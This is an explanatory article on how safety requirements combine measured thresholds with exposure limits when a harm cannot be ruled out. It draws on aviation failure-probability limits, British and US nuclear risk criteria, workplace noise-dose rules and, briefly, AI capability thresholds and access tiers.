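# Setting safety requirements with measured thresholds and exposure limits when safety cannot be guaranteed

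## What a threshold-and-exposure requirement says, and when one is needed

A safety requirement is a written condition that a product or system must meet before and during use. Some safety requirements rule out a harm entirely. A threshold-and-exposure requirement is used when a harm remains possible, and it sets two numbers to keep that harm rare or small. The threshold is a stated value of something engineers can measure, such as a stopping distance or a failure rate. The exposure limit caps how much opportunity a hazard (any condition that can lead to harm) has to cause damage. Rules of this form govern how long a worker may stand beside a loud machine, how many hours an airliner may fly before mechanics check it for hidden faults, and which customers may use an AI model that could help attackers.

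Safety engineers regard such rules as ordinary. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for standards writers from the international bodies ISO and IEC, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that society accepts in a given context. It advises writers to avoid the word "safe" where they can, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard. Airline passengers have no proof that a plane cannot crash and rely on a very low rate of fatal accidents per flight. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the fatality risk of commercial jets in 2022 as 0.11 per million flights, so someone who flew every day would fly for about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident.

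### What a guarantee covers

A hard guarantee establishes that a harm cannot occur as long as certain conditions hold. Sometimes the design provides it, as when a machine has no moving parts and so cannot crush a hand. For software, the guarantee can be a proof, which is a mathematical argument, checked by computer, that a program does what its specification requires on every possible input. One such proof exists for seL4, a kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart). According to *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), it covers about 8,700 lines of code and took years of expert work on the specification.

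Even that proof has conditions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them, including that the hardware works as the formal model predicts and that about 340 lines of hand-written low-level code and roughly 1,200 lines of startup code are correct. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, the proof no longer applies. Physical guarantees are also conditional. In Compliance's engineering column *Absolute Safety* gives the example of electrical insulation rated at 3,000 volts, which protects completely against shock up to that voltage but not at 10,000 volts.

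A guarantee is as good after a million hours as after one, as long as its conditions hold. A bounded risk only limits how often harm occurs, so the expected number of harms it allows rises with every hour, use or person added. A requirement without a guarantee therefore needs an exposure limit as well as a threshold. The conditions of a guarantee often need a threshold too, such as keeping the voltage under 3,000 volts.

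### Why the guarantee is often missing

Careful development can remove design mistakes, but random hardware failures persist however well a company follows its standards, and the realistic aim is to detect them and act, according to the trade magazine article *Streamline functional safety certification for automotive industrial apps* in Electronic Design. These failures follow a probability distribution, according to the chip maker Microchip's glossary, *Abbreviations and Definitions*, so engineers can state a failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour of operation.

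The environment causes a different difficulty, because nobody can list everything that will happen in it. When the Golden Gate Bridge turned 50, the authorities closed it to vehicles and let pedestrians on. In Compliance recounts that they realised during the festivities that the crowd weighed far more than any traffic load. The bridge stood, but its design had not allowed for this case. The National Academies distinguish closed worlds, which engineers have fully mapped and modelled, from open worlds such as city streets, where new obstacles and behaviour keep turning up. A proof that assumes a closed world therefore gives little assurance about an open one.

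Learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules, are also often impossible to prove safe. A proof needs a specification, and for many learned tasks no one can write a complete one. For example, no exact rule separates every image of a pedestrian from every image without one, which is why engineers use training data. The textbook chapter *Safety* therefore treats learned models as unreliable components, around which engineers must build a safe system. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, add that engineers of critical software can at least consider it possible that a program is perfect, but failures of learned models are too easy to find for engineers to think the same of them.

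An error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while the National Academies cite failure rates below one in a billion for critical subsystems. They call this gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the 5 percent is per image, safety standards commonly count dangerous failures per hour, and many wrong labels would hurt nobody. Still, no plausible conversion would close the gap. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) concludes that where training cannot reduce errors enough, measures during operation, such as checking whether a detected pedestrian moves at a feasible speed, must reduce the remaining risk to a tolerable level.

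### The six parts of the requirement

Suppose a hospital wants a small self-driving cart to carry linen along a corridor. A learned component spots people in its way. The hospital calls it a "miss" when the cart stops less than half a metre from a person or fails to stop at all, and it writes this requirement:

*The cart may miss in no more than 1 in 10,000 encounters with a person. It may have at most 20,000 encounters a year. Before entering service it must complete 30,000 encounters in this corridor, at working speed, without a miss. A sixth miss within twelve months takes it out of service until an engineer has found and fixed the cause.*

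Those four sentences contain six parts, and the requirement fails in a different way when any one of them is absent.

| Part | In the cart's requirement | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | The gap between cart and person when the cart stops | The supplier reports accuracy on photographs, and nobody checks whether the cart stops |
| Limit | A miss in at most 1 in 10,000 | The hospital records every gap, and every result passes |
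| Unit of exposure | Per encounter with a person | The supplier reads "1 in 10,000" as per camera image; at ten images a second that allows an error every 17 minutes |
| Permitted exposure | 20,000 encounters a year | The hospital buys nine more carts; each one meets the limit, and expected misses rise from 2 a year to 20 |
| Evidence that counts | 30,000 encounters without a miss | The supplier shows 500 clean runs, which a cart ten times worse than the limit would manage about 60 percent of the time |
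| Action on breach | Out of service after the sixth miss in twelve months | The misses pile up in a log while hospital and supplier argue about what they mean |

The figures for evidence and breach are calculated from the limit. If encounters are independent, a cart that misses at a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has less than a 5 percent chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a miss, so such a run is fair evidence that the true rate is lower. At the limit, the hospital should expect two misses a year. Six or more would occur by chance in fewer than two years out of a hundred, so a sixth miss in a year is a good reason to doubt that the cart meets the limit.

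No test can separate a cart just inside the limit from one just outside it, so the evidence clause always includes a choice about how much error to allow. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (2020) makes this choice explicit for a set of machines that an inspector tries repeatedly. An inspector who gives up the demand for perfect safety must set three numbers: the safety threshold, a slack (the margin between the threshold and a clearly acceptable machine) and an allowed probability of error. The method then removes every unsafe machine after a bounded amount of testing.

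ISO/IEC ask for something close to this when a standard prescribes performance: a list of the risks, a clear performance requirement for each protective measure, and a detailed method for verifying it. These cover the quantity, the limit and the evidence, but not the unit of exposure, the permitted exposure or the action to take on a breach, so a drafter who relied on them alone could write an incomplete requirement.

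### What the limit is on, and how to count exposure

Drafters can set a threshold on harm itself, on failure probability, or on performance. A threshold on harm, such as one serious injury per ten million hours, directly limits what people care about, but serious harm is usually too rare to measure before a product is in wide use. ISO/IEC caution that a clean accident record does not necessarily imply a low risk. A threshold on failure probability, like the cart's, is easier to test, but someone must then estimate how often a failure hurts anyone. Performance thresholds are easier still to test. ISO/IEC's example is a required stopping distance for a machine travelling at 20 km/h. A test crew can check that distance in an afternoon, but the requirement protects people only if the distance was well chosen.

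A capability threshold is the furthest from the harm, so it gives the earliest warning but depends on the longest chain of assumptions. It describes what a system can do, whether or not anyone has used it that way, and developers of advanced AI models use it to trigger stronger safeguards. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that a model can cross one developer's capability threshold while staying below another developer's threshold on expected harm.

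The unit of exposure should depend on how the hazard acts. Hours suit a hazard that is always present, such as noise, while uses suit equipment that matters only when it is needed, such as an airbag. For learned systems, Bensalem and colleagues use both the probability of failing on a random demand and the probability of running without failure for a given time, such as the next hour. Converting between the two kinds of measure depends on how often the equipment is used. A brake that fails once in a million applications fails about once in 10,000 hours on a city bus that brakes 100 times an hour, and once in 200,000 hours on a motorway coach that brakes five times an hour. Applying the coach's hourly limit to the bus would therefore require a brake that is 20 times more reliable per application.

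Counting people makes sense where each person faces the hazard roughly once, as in a medical trial that enrols 100 patients before anyone considers enrolling 1,000. For software that anyone could copy, breadth of access is a more natural measure. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) rates access on a scale from 0, no access, to 1, anonymous download without restriction. Access is a less tidy measure than hours because moving towards 1 adds users and also weakens the developer's power to identify them, cut them off or patch the system, so each use becomes riskier as the number of uses grows.

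### Expected harm

One relation ties these pieces together:

**expected harm = exposure × probability of harm per unit of exposure × size of harm**

or, in symbols, H = E × p × h. For the cart, E is 20,000 encounters a year. If one miss in 50 injures someone, p is 1/10,000 × 1/50, or 2 in a million. If an injury costs ten working days on average, h is 10. Then H = 20,000 × 0.000002 × 10 = 0.4 lost working days a year, with an injury about once in 25 years.

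Under this relation, a threshold and an exposure limit can substitute for each other. Once a responsible body has fixed the tolerable H, halving the exposure permits twice the probability of harm per encounter, so a hospital with a less safe cart could run it in a quieter corridor. ISO/IEC use the same factors but include exposure in the probability of harm, along with the chance that a hazardous event occurs and the possibility of avoiding injury. Keeping exposure separate is useful because the operator can often change it at once, whereas lowering p may take months of engineering.

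Anterola and colleagues apply the relation to cyberattacks. For each route of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the probability of success and the harm per success, then add up the results. They subtract the harm attackers would do without AI and multiply the difference by a factor for the form of release, which equals 1 for a model open to the public through an online service. They offer their input values only as illustrations, and the structure of the calculation is more dependable than any total it produces.

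Multiplying the three terms can mislead in several ways. The terms may not be independent. In an example that *Safety* borrows from the engineer Nancy Leveson, thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but they also raise the pressure at which it bursts and make the explosion worse. The thicker walls lower p but raise h, and a valve that releases gas early would have been a better choice. The value of p can also change over time. The chance that a hidden fault is present grows with the time since the last inspection, so aviation rules limit the interval between inspections. Finally, expected harm is an average and doesn't show how the harm is distributed. A hazard that kills one person every year and a hazard that kills a thousand people once in a thousand years have the same expected harm, but few regulators would treat them alike.

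### When to insist on a guarantee

Where a guarantee is easy to get, the drafter should demand it rather than accept a bounded risk. ISO/IEC rank the measures: design the hazard out first, then add guards, and rely on instructions last, because guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. A guarantee is often available for part of a system even when none is available for the whole. For example, a motor that cannot push the linen cart faster than a slow walk limits the harm from a collision, whatever the learned component does.

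Guaranteeing properties of software now takes far less effort than it used to. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. The effort required is therefore now a weak reason to forgo a proof for conventional code with a clear specification. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue that the difficulty has moved to stating the right theorem. They cite an AI tool that had to translate a deliberately false claim into formal language: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct answer is 45. The tool made x a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the premise was impossible and any conclusion followed from it, including the false one. A guarantee therefore takes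 little effort only when people can also easily check that it covers the right property.

The stronger reason to insist on a guarantee is that some harms are irreversible. A threshold-and-exposure requirement assumes that somebody will be there to notice a breach, act on it and tighten the limit. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) analyses the strictest version of this scheme, in which an inspector tries machines one after another and discards any that cause damage even once. The method never discards a safe machine and finds all the unsafe ones in finite expected time. However, the inspector can identify an unsafe machine only by letting it do damage, so the method is acceptable for harms like a jammed conveyor but useless for harms that nobody could recover from.

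The case for requiring a guarantee begins when a single failure would destroy the ability to correct course, or would do damage so wide that no later improvement could make up for it. Loss of life alone does not meet this standard of irreversibility. Every air crash is irreversible for the people aboard, but societies accept a small rate of crashes because investigators can learn from each one and make later flights safer. If a guarantee is needed and none is available, the permitted exposure should be zero. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* contains a rule of this kind for AI, that nobody should build or deploy a system above a set capability ceiling under any access regime. The expected-harm relation alone would not produce this rule, because any finite harm looks tolerable when E is small enough.

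## Deciding how much risk to accept per hour, per use or per year

Somebody at the hospital had to choose the linen cart's limit of 1 miss in 10,000 encounters. Testing can establish whether a cart meets the limit, and the expected-harm relation gives the number of injuries the limit would permit, but the hospital still has to decide how many injuries it should permit. Regulators of aircraft, reactors and factories have faced the same decision, and some have published their reasoning.

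Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992). By its definitions, people tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it, and expect it to be reduced further where possible. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. A limit on tolerable risk is therefore the highest level a regulator will allow, and a designer should normally aim well below it.

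### Why the number needs a denominator

A risk of "one in a million" is meaningless without a period or occasion, such as an hour, a use or a year. If a hazard is always present, a risk of one in a million per hour is about 1 in 114 per year, because a year has 8,760 hours.

The choice of denominator can also change how risks compare. HSE put the annual risk of death at about 1 in 100 for someone who climbs rocks solo for five hours every weekend, and at about 1 in 1,000 for high-risk groups in industries such as mining. The climber's annual risk is therefore ten times the miner's. But the climber spends only 260 hours a year on the rock, while a miner might work 2,000 hours. Per hour, the climber's risk is about 4 in 100,000 and the miner's is 1 in 2 million, a difference of nearly 80 times. The hourly figure is more useful for deciding whether to spend one more hour on the activity, though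 the annual figure better indicates whether someone will survive the year.

A risk limit needs to define the harm as precisely as the period. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, American regulatory staff suggested a limit of one serious accident per million reactor-years in 1973, counting any accident that exceeded certain radiation doses as serious. Three years later the regulator's advisory committee proposed the same limit but defined a serious accident as one about as harmful as the crash of a mid-sized airliner, so the same number permitted more harm.

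### The aircraft ladder

The US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) grades failure conditions by their effects on the aircraft and the people in it. A failure condition is a state caused by one or more failures, such as the loss of all braking. The worse the effect, the lower the average probability per flight hour that the agency allows.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour | How often the FAA expects it |
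|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, physical discomfort | About 10^-3 (1 in 1,000) | Once or more in the life of each aircraft |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 10^-5 (1 in 100,000) | Several times across a number of aircraft of the type |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10^-7 (1 in 10 million) | A few times in the life of all aircraft of the type |
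| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 10^-9 (1 in a billion) | Never in the life of all aircraft of the type |

Each step up in severity, from major to hazardous to catastrophic, cuts the allowed probability of failure by a factor of 100. This would keep probability times harm constant only if each category were 100 times as harmful as the one below it. The catastrophic category doesn't track harm that closely, because a 50-seat aircraft and a 500-seat aircraft have the same limit even though a crash of the larger one could kill ten times as many people.

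The FAA does not treat a low calculated probability as sufficient. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer calculates it to be. The FAA also gives little weight to a calculated 10^-9 if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Because data on component failures are imprecise, a result of up to three times 10^-9 can still meet the requirement of "on the order of 10^-9". In 2024, the FAA added separate limits to the rule behind the circular for faults that can stay hidden for more than one flight.

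### Where one in a billion came from

According to the FAA, the figure of 10^-9 goes back to British work on Concorde in the 1960s. The British authority estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that the design of aircraft systems caused roughly 10 percent of them. It reasoned that systems on a new aircraft should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours, or 10^-7 per hour.

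While certifying Concorde, the authority recognised that analysing every hazard to prove that the total stayed under 10^-7 was onerous and somewhat impractical. It simplified the task by assuming that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions in its systems. It divided the budget equally among them:

**10^-7 per hour ÷ 100 conditions = 10^-9 per hour for each condition**

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values because it judges that aircraft built under them, together with fail-safe design, have proved acceptably safe in service. One in a billion is the share given to each possible type of failure from a total allowed risk, which was based on the accident record of the 1960s. Anyone who uses the figure in another field also adopts an assumption about how many ways a 1960s airliner could fail.

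A fleet calculation makes the budget concrete. Suppose a manufacturer sells 2,000 aircraft of one type and each flies 50,000 hours before it retires. The fleet flies 100 million hours in total. For one failure condition at exactly the limit, the expected number of events is

**100,000,000 hours × 10^-9 per hour = 0.1**

There is then about a 10 percent chance that this failure ever happens to any aircraft of the type, which roughly fits the FAA's description of an event that nobody expects to occur. But if the type has 100 such conditions, all at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes is 10. With 1,000 conditions it would be 100, or one per million hours, which is the rate of severe accidents from all causes that the British authority started from. A limit on each condition caps the total only if someone also counts the conditions. The FAA replies that the values are not targets for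 accident rates, only aids for judging hazards that statistics can describe. Its stronger evidence is the service record, which includes every accident, even those that no analyst foresaw.

### A fraction of background risk

The NRC instead based its quantitative safety objectives for nuclear power on the risks that people near a plant already face. For an average individual near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from other accidents. For the population in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes. The NRC published these objectives in a policy statement rather than a regulation, but they have shaped its decisions about when to require safety improvements.

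HSE put the average risk of fatal cancer in Britain at about 1 in 300 a year. The cancer objective is one-thousandth of that, or roughly 1 in 300,000 a year.

This method is easy for anyone to understand because it allows the plant to add almost nothing to the dangers people already face. Its weakness is that the permitted risk rises and falls with the background risk. If accidents on the roads and at home became twice as common, the permitted risk of prompt death from a reactor would double, although the reactor would be no more useful than before. Background risk also varies between people, so a fixed fraction of the average adds proportionally more to the risk of the young. HSE gives the annual chance of dying from any cause as about 1 in 1,100 for a man of 20 and 1 in 65 for a man of 60. The fraction also applies to each source separately, so ten industries that each added the permitted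 0.1 percent would together add 1 percent.

The advisory committee's 1980 trial proposal, described in the NRC history, used coal power as one of its benchmarks for nuclear risk. The committee cited estimates that pollution from a coal-fired plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly a year's output from a large power station. It proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output and aim for fewer than 2. The comparison suits a choice between two ways of making electricity, but almost any risk would look tolerable next to a harmful enough alternative.

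### Three bands and a duty to reduce

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets two thresholds for the yearly risk of death. The upper threshold is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose the risk. HSE regards any risk above it as unacceptable whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases. The lower threshold is 1 in a million for both groups, and HSE calls risks below it broadly acceptable. A risk between the two thresholds is tolerable only if the people responsible have made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

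HSE based its thresholds on risks that people already ran. A risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted, and only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots exceeded it. HSE set the public's limit ten times lower, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. It compared the lower threshold to the risk of electrocution at home, a risk that does not change how people behave.

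Whether an employer must reduce a risk depends on the costs and benefits of doing so. Suppose a new guard would cut the annual risk of death for 200 workers from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000 and would last 20 years. It would prevent 200 × 0.0001 × 20 = 0.4 deaths on average. HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million in 2001, so the benefit is worth about £400,000. If the guard costs £300,000, the employer must fit it. The employer would probably have to fit it even at £600,000, because under the British test employers are excused only when the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, as it would be at £20 million.

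In practice this duty matters more than the upper limits, which HSE concedes "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the annual risk of death was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and related work, so even in dangerous industries the risk was less than a tenth of the workers' limit of 1 in 1,000. Almost every employer would already have met a requirement that copied this limit but left out the duty.

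The bands also combine principles that are inadequate on their own. A fixed ceiling protects each individual but may require huge spending to remove a small risk. Weighing costs against benefits avoids that waste but sets no upper limit on the risk one person may have to bear. Requiring everyone to use the best available technology ignores cost. In HSE's example, a furniture factory would have to meet a medicine factory's standards of cleanliness.

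### How the unit changes the answer

The aircraft limit is per flight hour and the British bands are per year, so multiplying the limit by the hours a person flies in a year makes them comparable. If the whole budget of 10^-7 catastrophes per flight hour is used and nobody survives one, a passenger who flies 20 hours a year runs a risk of 2 in a million, just above the line for broadly acceptable risk. At the same hourly rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year runs a risk of 8 in 100,000, which is 40 times higher and well inside the tolerable band for workers.

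Some failures matter only at one moment of a flight, such as landing. Suppose a fault causes a catastrophe in 5 of every billion landings. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, the risk is 0.5 in a billion per hour, which is within the limit. Averaged over a one-hour flight, it is 5 in a billion per hour, which exceeds the limit, although both landings are equally dangerous. The FAA therefore applies the limit per flight to such failures. To convert the risk per flight to an hourly figure, manufacturers divide it by one hour, however long the flight lasts.

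**Average risk or risk to the most exposed person.** An inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point suggested a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year on the average risk to workers at a plant. HSE declined to make that a regulatory limit, because the average depends on which people the operator counts. If 100 workers each face a risk of 1 in 1,000 and the operator adds 900 office staff who face none, the average falls to 1 in 10,000, although the risk to the 100 workers is unchanged.

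A risk limit can apply to each plant or to a whole programme. In 1988 HSE judged that one considerable accident per 10,000 years would be just tolerable for an entire programme of modern reactors. Divided equally, that allows each reactor one accident in 200,000 years if there are 20 reactors, and one in 500,000 if there are 50. The 1992 revision replaced the programme limit with a limit on each plant, partly because companies would propose stations one at a time and nobody knew the risks of future designs. HSE acknowledged that there must be some maximum number of reactors that the country could tolerate, but a limit per plant does not set that maximum.

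A drafter who expects use to grow needs a limit on total harm as well as on each user's risk. Suppose a device kills one user in a million each year, which is HSE's upper limit for broadly acceptable risk. With 10,000 users, the expected toll is one death a century. With 100 million users, it is 100 deaths a year, although each user's risk is the same. HSE's separate criterion for large accidents treats an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. That criterion would not apply to the device, because its victims die one at a time. If a regulator tolerates at most one death a year, a device with this risk can have at most a million users, and its maker would have to make it 100 times safer to reach 100 million.

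### Who makes the choice

Critics object that such numbers present a moral choice as a technical one, and that the people who set them are often not those who bear the risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that a criterion for acceptable risk may reflect a particular ethical viewpoint, which its users rarely make explicit. Setting a threshold such as 10^-9 requires weighing harms against benefits, deciding how much the cost of safety measures should count, and choosing how to treat uncertainty, but the figure alone does not show this reasoning.

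The history of these limits supports the objection. The aircraft budget came from accident rates that passengers of the 1960s had no say in, and the British limit for workers came from risks that miners and builders already ran. Taking a dangerous job is weak evidence that a worker thought the danger fair, since some workers may have had no better offer. HSE based its criterion for accidents that kill 50 people on an industrial complex at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk remaining after improvements just tolerable. The risk that one community had to live with was then used to judge risks to others.

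Regulators who set no numerical limit still accept some level of risk. Before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had safety goals, American regulators licensed reactors on the finding that they posed "no undue risk". They did not quantify the risk they were accepting, and until 1975 they had no method for doing so. People near the plants bore that risk without a figure they could dispute.

British experience suggests that people can challenge a risk limit more specifically when it is published as a number than when a regulator says only that a risk is acceptable. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish its guidelines so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond. HSE did so in 1988. At the Hinkley Point inquiry that followed, the inspector, Michael Barnes, argued for a limit on public risk of 1 in 100,000 a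 year, ten times stricter than HSE's. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for industry in general but adopted the stricter figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations.

The reply is partly persuasive, but a stated number can also be misleading. Koessler and colleagues argue that fixing a threshold in advance limits motivated reasoning about what risk is acceptable, but they warn that it also gives companies a reason to produce artificially low risk estimates. Anyone who publishes a limit therefore also needs to publish its unit, the reasons for choosing it and the method for estimating the risk.

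Who sets the limit also matters. *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, by Özcan, reports that government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk in nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation, and Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to do it. Britain is now reconsidering that question. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk, to correct what it called an overly conservative culture. In March 2026, ministers promised an independent expert panel to review how regulators and industry interpret the framework, according to Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), a record of the government's statement to Parliament. Elected ministers have a better claim than officials to decide what the public should tolerate, but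 these ministers also want reactors built faster, so people living near the sites have good reason to ask for the panel's reasoning as well as its numbers.

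## Trading the level of a hazard against time: noise, robot contact and insulin dosing

On a factory floor, a safety officer can measure how loud a machine is and how long somebody works beside it, but not a one-in-a-thousand risk, so whoever writes the requirement has to turn the tolerable risk into limits on noise level and time. When harm builds up over time, a limit on one is of little use without a limit on the other. A minute beside a loud press may do no lasting damage, while forty years beside a quieter one can leave a worker hard of hearing. Safety engineers therefore combine level and time into a dose, which is the exposure a person receives relative to the exposure allowed. To do that, they must decide how much to shorten the allowed time for a given rise in level, and they need separate evidence for that decision.

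### How the noise limit works

Hygienists measure workplace noise in A-weighted decibels (dBA), a scale adjusted for the ear's sensitivity to different pitches. The scale is logarithmic, so doubling the sound energy adds about 3 decibels (10 × log10(2)).

The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) studies workplace hazards and recommends limits to the regulators who enforce them. The limit in NIOSH's *Criteria for a Recommended Standard* (1998) is an average of 85 dBA over an eight-hour day, and the permitted time halves with every 3 decibels above that. As a formula:

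**T = 8 / 2^((L − 85) / 3)**

Here L is the noise level in dBA and T is the permitted time in hours. A level of 100 dBA is 15 decibels above the limit, or five steps of 3 decibels. Halving eight hours five times gives 15 minutes, which is how long a worker may spend in that noise each day.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces safety law in most American workplaces, allows eight hours at 90 dBA and halves the time with every 5 decibels above that. A worker may therefore spend two hours at 100 dBA, eight times as long as under the other rule. The gap between the two rules widens as the noise gets louder.

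| Noise level | Permitted time, NIOSH | Permitted time, OSHA |
|---|---|---|
| 90 dBA | 2 hours 31 minutes | 8 hours |
| 95 dBA | 48 minutes | 4 hours |
| 100 dBA | 15 minutes | 2 hours |
| 110 dBA | 90 seconds | 30 minutes |
| 115 dBA | 28 seconds | 15 minutes |

Few people work in one steady noise all day, so hygienists add up the fractions of permitted time that a worker uses at each level:

**D = 100 × (C1/T1 + C2/T2 + … + Cn/Tn)**

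Each C is the time spent at a noise level, and each T is the time permitted at that level. Suppose a worker spends four hours at 85 dBA, one hour at 91 dBA and ten minutes at 100 dBA. The permitted times are eight hours, two hours and 15 minutes, so the three periods use 50, 50 and 67 percent of the permitted daily dose. Each period alone would be within the limit, but the total is 167 percent, equivalent to eight hours at about 87 dBA.

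The noise dose is counted from zero each morning. This is reasonable only if the ears get some rest, and NIOSH's *Understanding Noise Exposure Limits* (2016) explains that the limit assumes quieter conditions for the other 16 hours of the day and at weekends. A machinist who plays in a band at night can stay within the limit at work and still receive a harmful dose.

### What 85 decibels permits

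The evidence behind the limit comes from 13 surveys that NIOSH ran between 1968 and 1971 in industries such as steelmaking, printing and trucking. Researchers collected more than 4,000 hearing tests. They left out workers whose past noise exposure they could not establish, and noise-exposed workers whose medical history explained abnormal hearing. That left 792 workers exposed to noise and 380 who were not. For each noise level, NIOSH estimated the excess risk, meaning the percentage of exposed workers with impaired hearing minus the percentage who would have had impaired hearing without the exposure.

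NIOSH estimates that about 8 percent of workers exposed to its limit, a daily average of 85 dBA, over a 40-year career would have impaired hearing because of their jobs. At OSHA's limit of 90 dBA, the estimate is about 25 percent. Because the lower limit still carries some risk, it is tolerable in the sense HSE uses, a level to stay below where possible. NIOSH advises workers to wear hearing protection whenever the noise exceeds 85 dBA, however briefly.

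These percentages depend on how impairment is defined and how the data are modeled. In 1972 NIOSH used the same surveys to estimate the excess risk at 85 dBA as 16 percent, twice the later figure. The earlier analysis averaged hearing at three frequencies and assumed that harm rises in a straight line with noise. The later one added a fourth frequency, 4,000 hertz, which matters for following speech in noisy places, and allowed for a curved relationship, which fitted the data better. NIOSH could not resolve the difference by studying newer workers, because so many Americans had worn hearing protectors since the early 1980s that measured noise no longer matched what reached their ears. The surveys also included too few people exposed to less than 85 dBA to give a firm estimate of the risk there.

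A stricter aim produces a much lower limit. In 1974 the US Environmental Protection Agency used the same evidence and the same 3-decibel exchange to recommend an average of no more than 75 dBA over eight hours for the general public. Counting 365 days a year instead of 250 working days accounts for only 1.6 decibels of the difference. The agency also wanted to protect 96 percent of the population, prevent annoyance as well as hearing loss, and allow for people who get no quiet rest, and it did not weigh the cost.

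### Three decibels or five

The 3-decibel exchange rate rests on the equal-energy hypothesis, which holds that equal amounts of sound energy do equal damage however they are spread over time. OSHA's 5-decibel exchange rate allows for breaks, because hearing partly recovers in quiet periods and an interrupted noise may do less harm than a continuous one with the same energy.

That allowance came from a much more careful scheme. In 1965 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences tried to predict the harm from almost any pattern of noise, using people's temporary hearing loss shortly after exposure. Its criteria were too complicated for general use, and a 1967 simplification assumed that breaks were equally long and evenly spaced through the day. In 1969 the Department of Labor issued a rule with different exchange rates for moderate noise and short loud bursts, but soon replaced it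 with a flat rate of 5 decibels. The rule now gives the same allowance to a worker who has no quiet breaks.

NIOSH recommended 5 decibels in 1972 but later changed to 3, after field studies had found that hearing loss from varying noise fitted the equal-energy prediction well. Animals do recover during quiet periods, and some older studies of foresters and miners found less hearing loss than the equal-energy rule predicts. But two NIOSH studies of workers with intermittent exposure did not confirm this, and factory breaks are noisier and less regular than those in the laboratory. NIOSH concludes that 3 decibels may be somewhat too strict for truly intermittent noise but that 5 decibels protects too little in most other cases. For a drafter who does not know the pattern of exposure in advance, 3 decibels is the better default.

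The best exchange rate also depends on which sound frequencies one most wants to keep hearing. An analysis for the US Air Force, which adopted a 4-decibel rate in 1973, found that a 3-decibel rate best protected hearing at 4,000 hertz, while a 5-decibel rate would be a good compromise if only the middle frequencies mattered.

### Where the exchange breaks down

Taken literally, the equal-energy rule would let someone receive a career's worth of noise in one day. Forty years of 250 shifts is 10,000 shifts, and 10,000 shifts at 85 dBA have the same total energy as one eight-hour shift at 125 dBA. Nobody believes that these do the same damage. The rule rests on data from workers exposed for eight hours a day over months or years, and the researchers Ward and Turner, who tested it on animals, suggested applying it only within a single day. The daily limit prevents trading exposure across days,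 since it allows less than three seconds at 125 dBA.

A single hammer blow or gunshot can injure the ear at once, so these sounds have a ceiling of 140 decibels of peak sound pressure, however much quiet follows. The hearing researcher W. Dixon Ward later called the number "little more than a guess", but experiments on chinchillas, adjusted for the animals' greater sensitivity, suggest a critical level between 139 and 145 decibels for humans. NIOSH sees no need for a ceiling on steady noise, because its formula already limits exposure to very loud noise to seconds.

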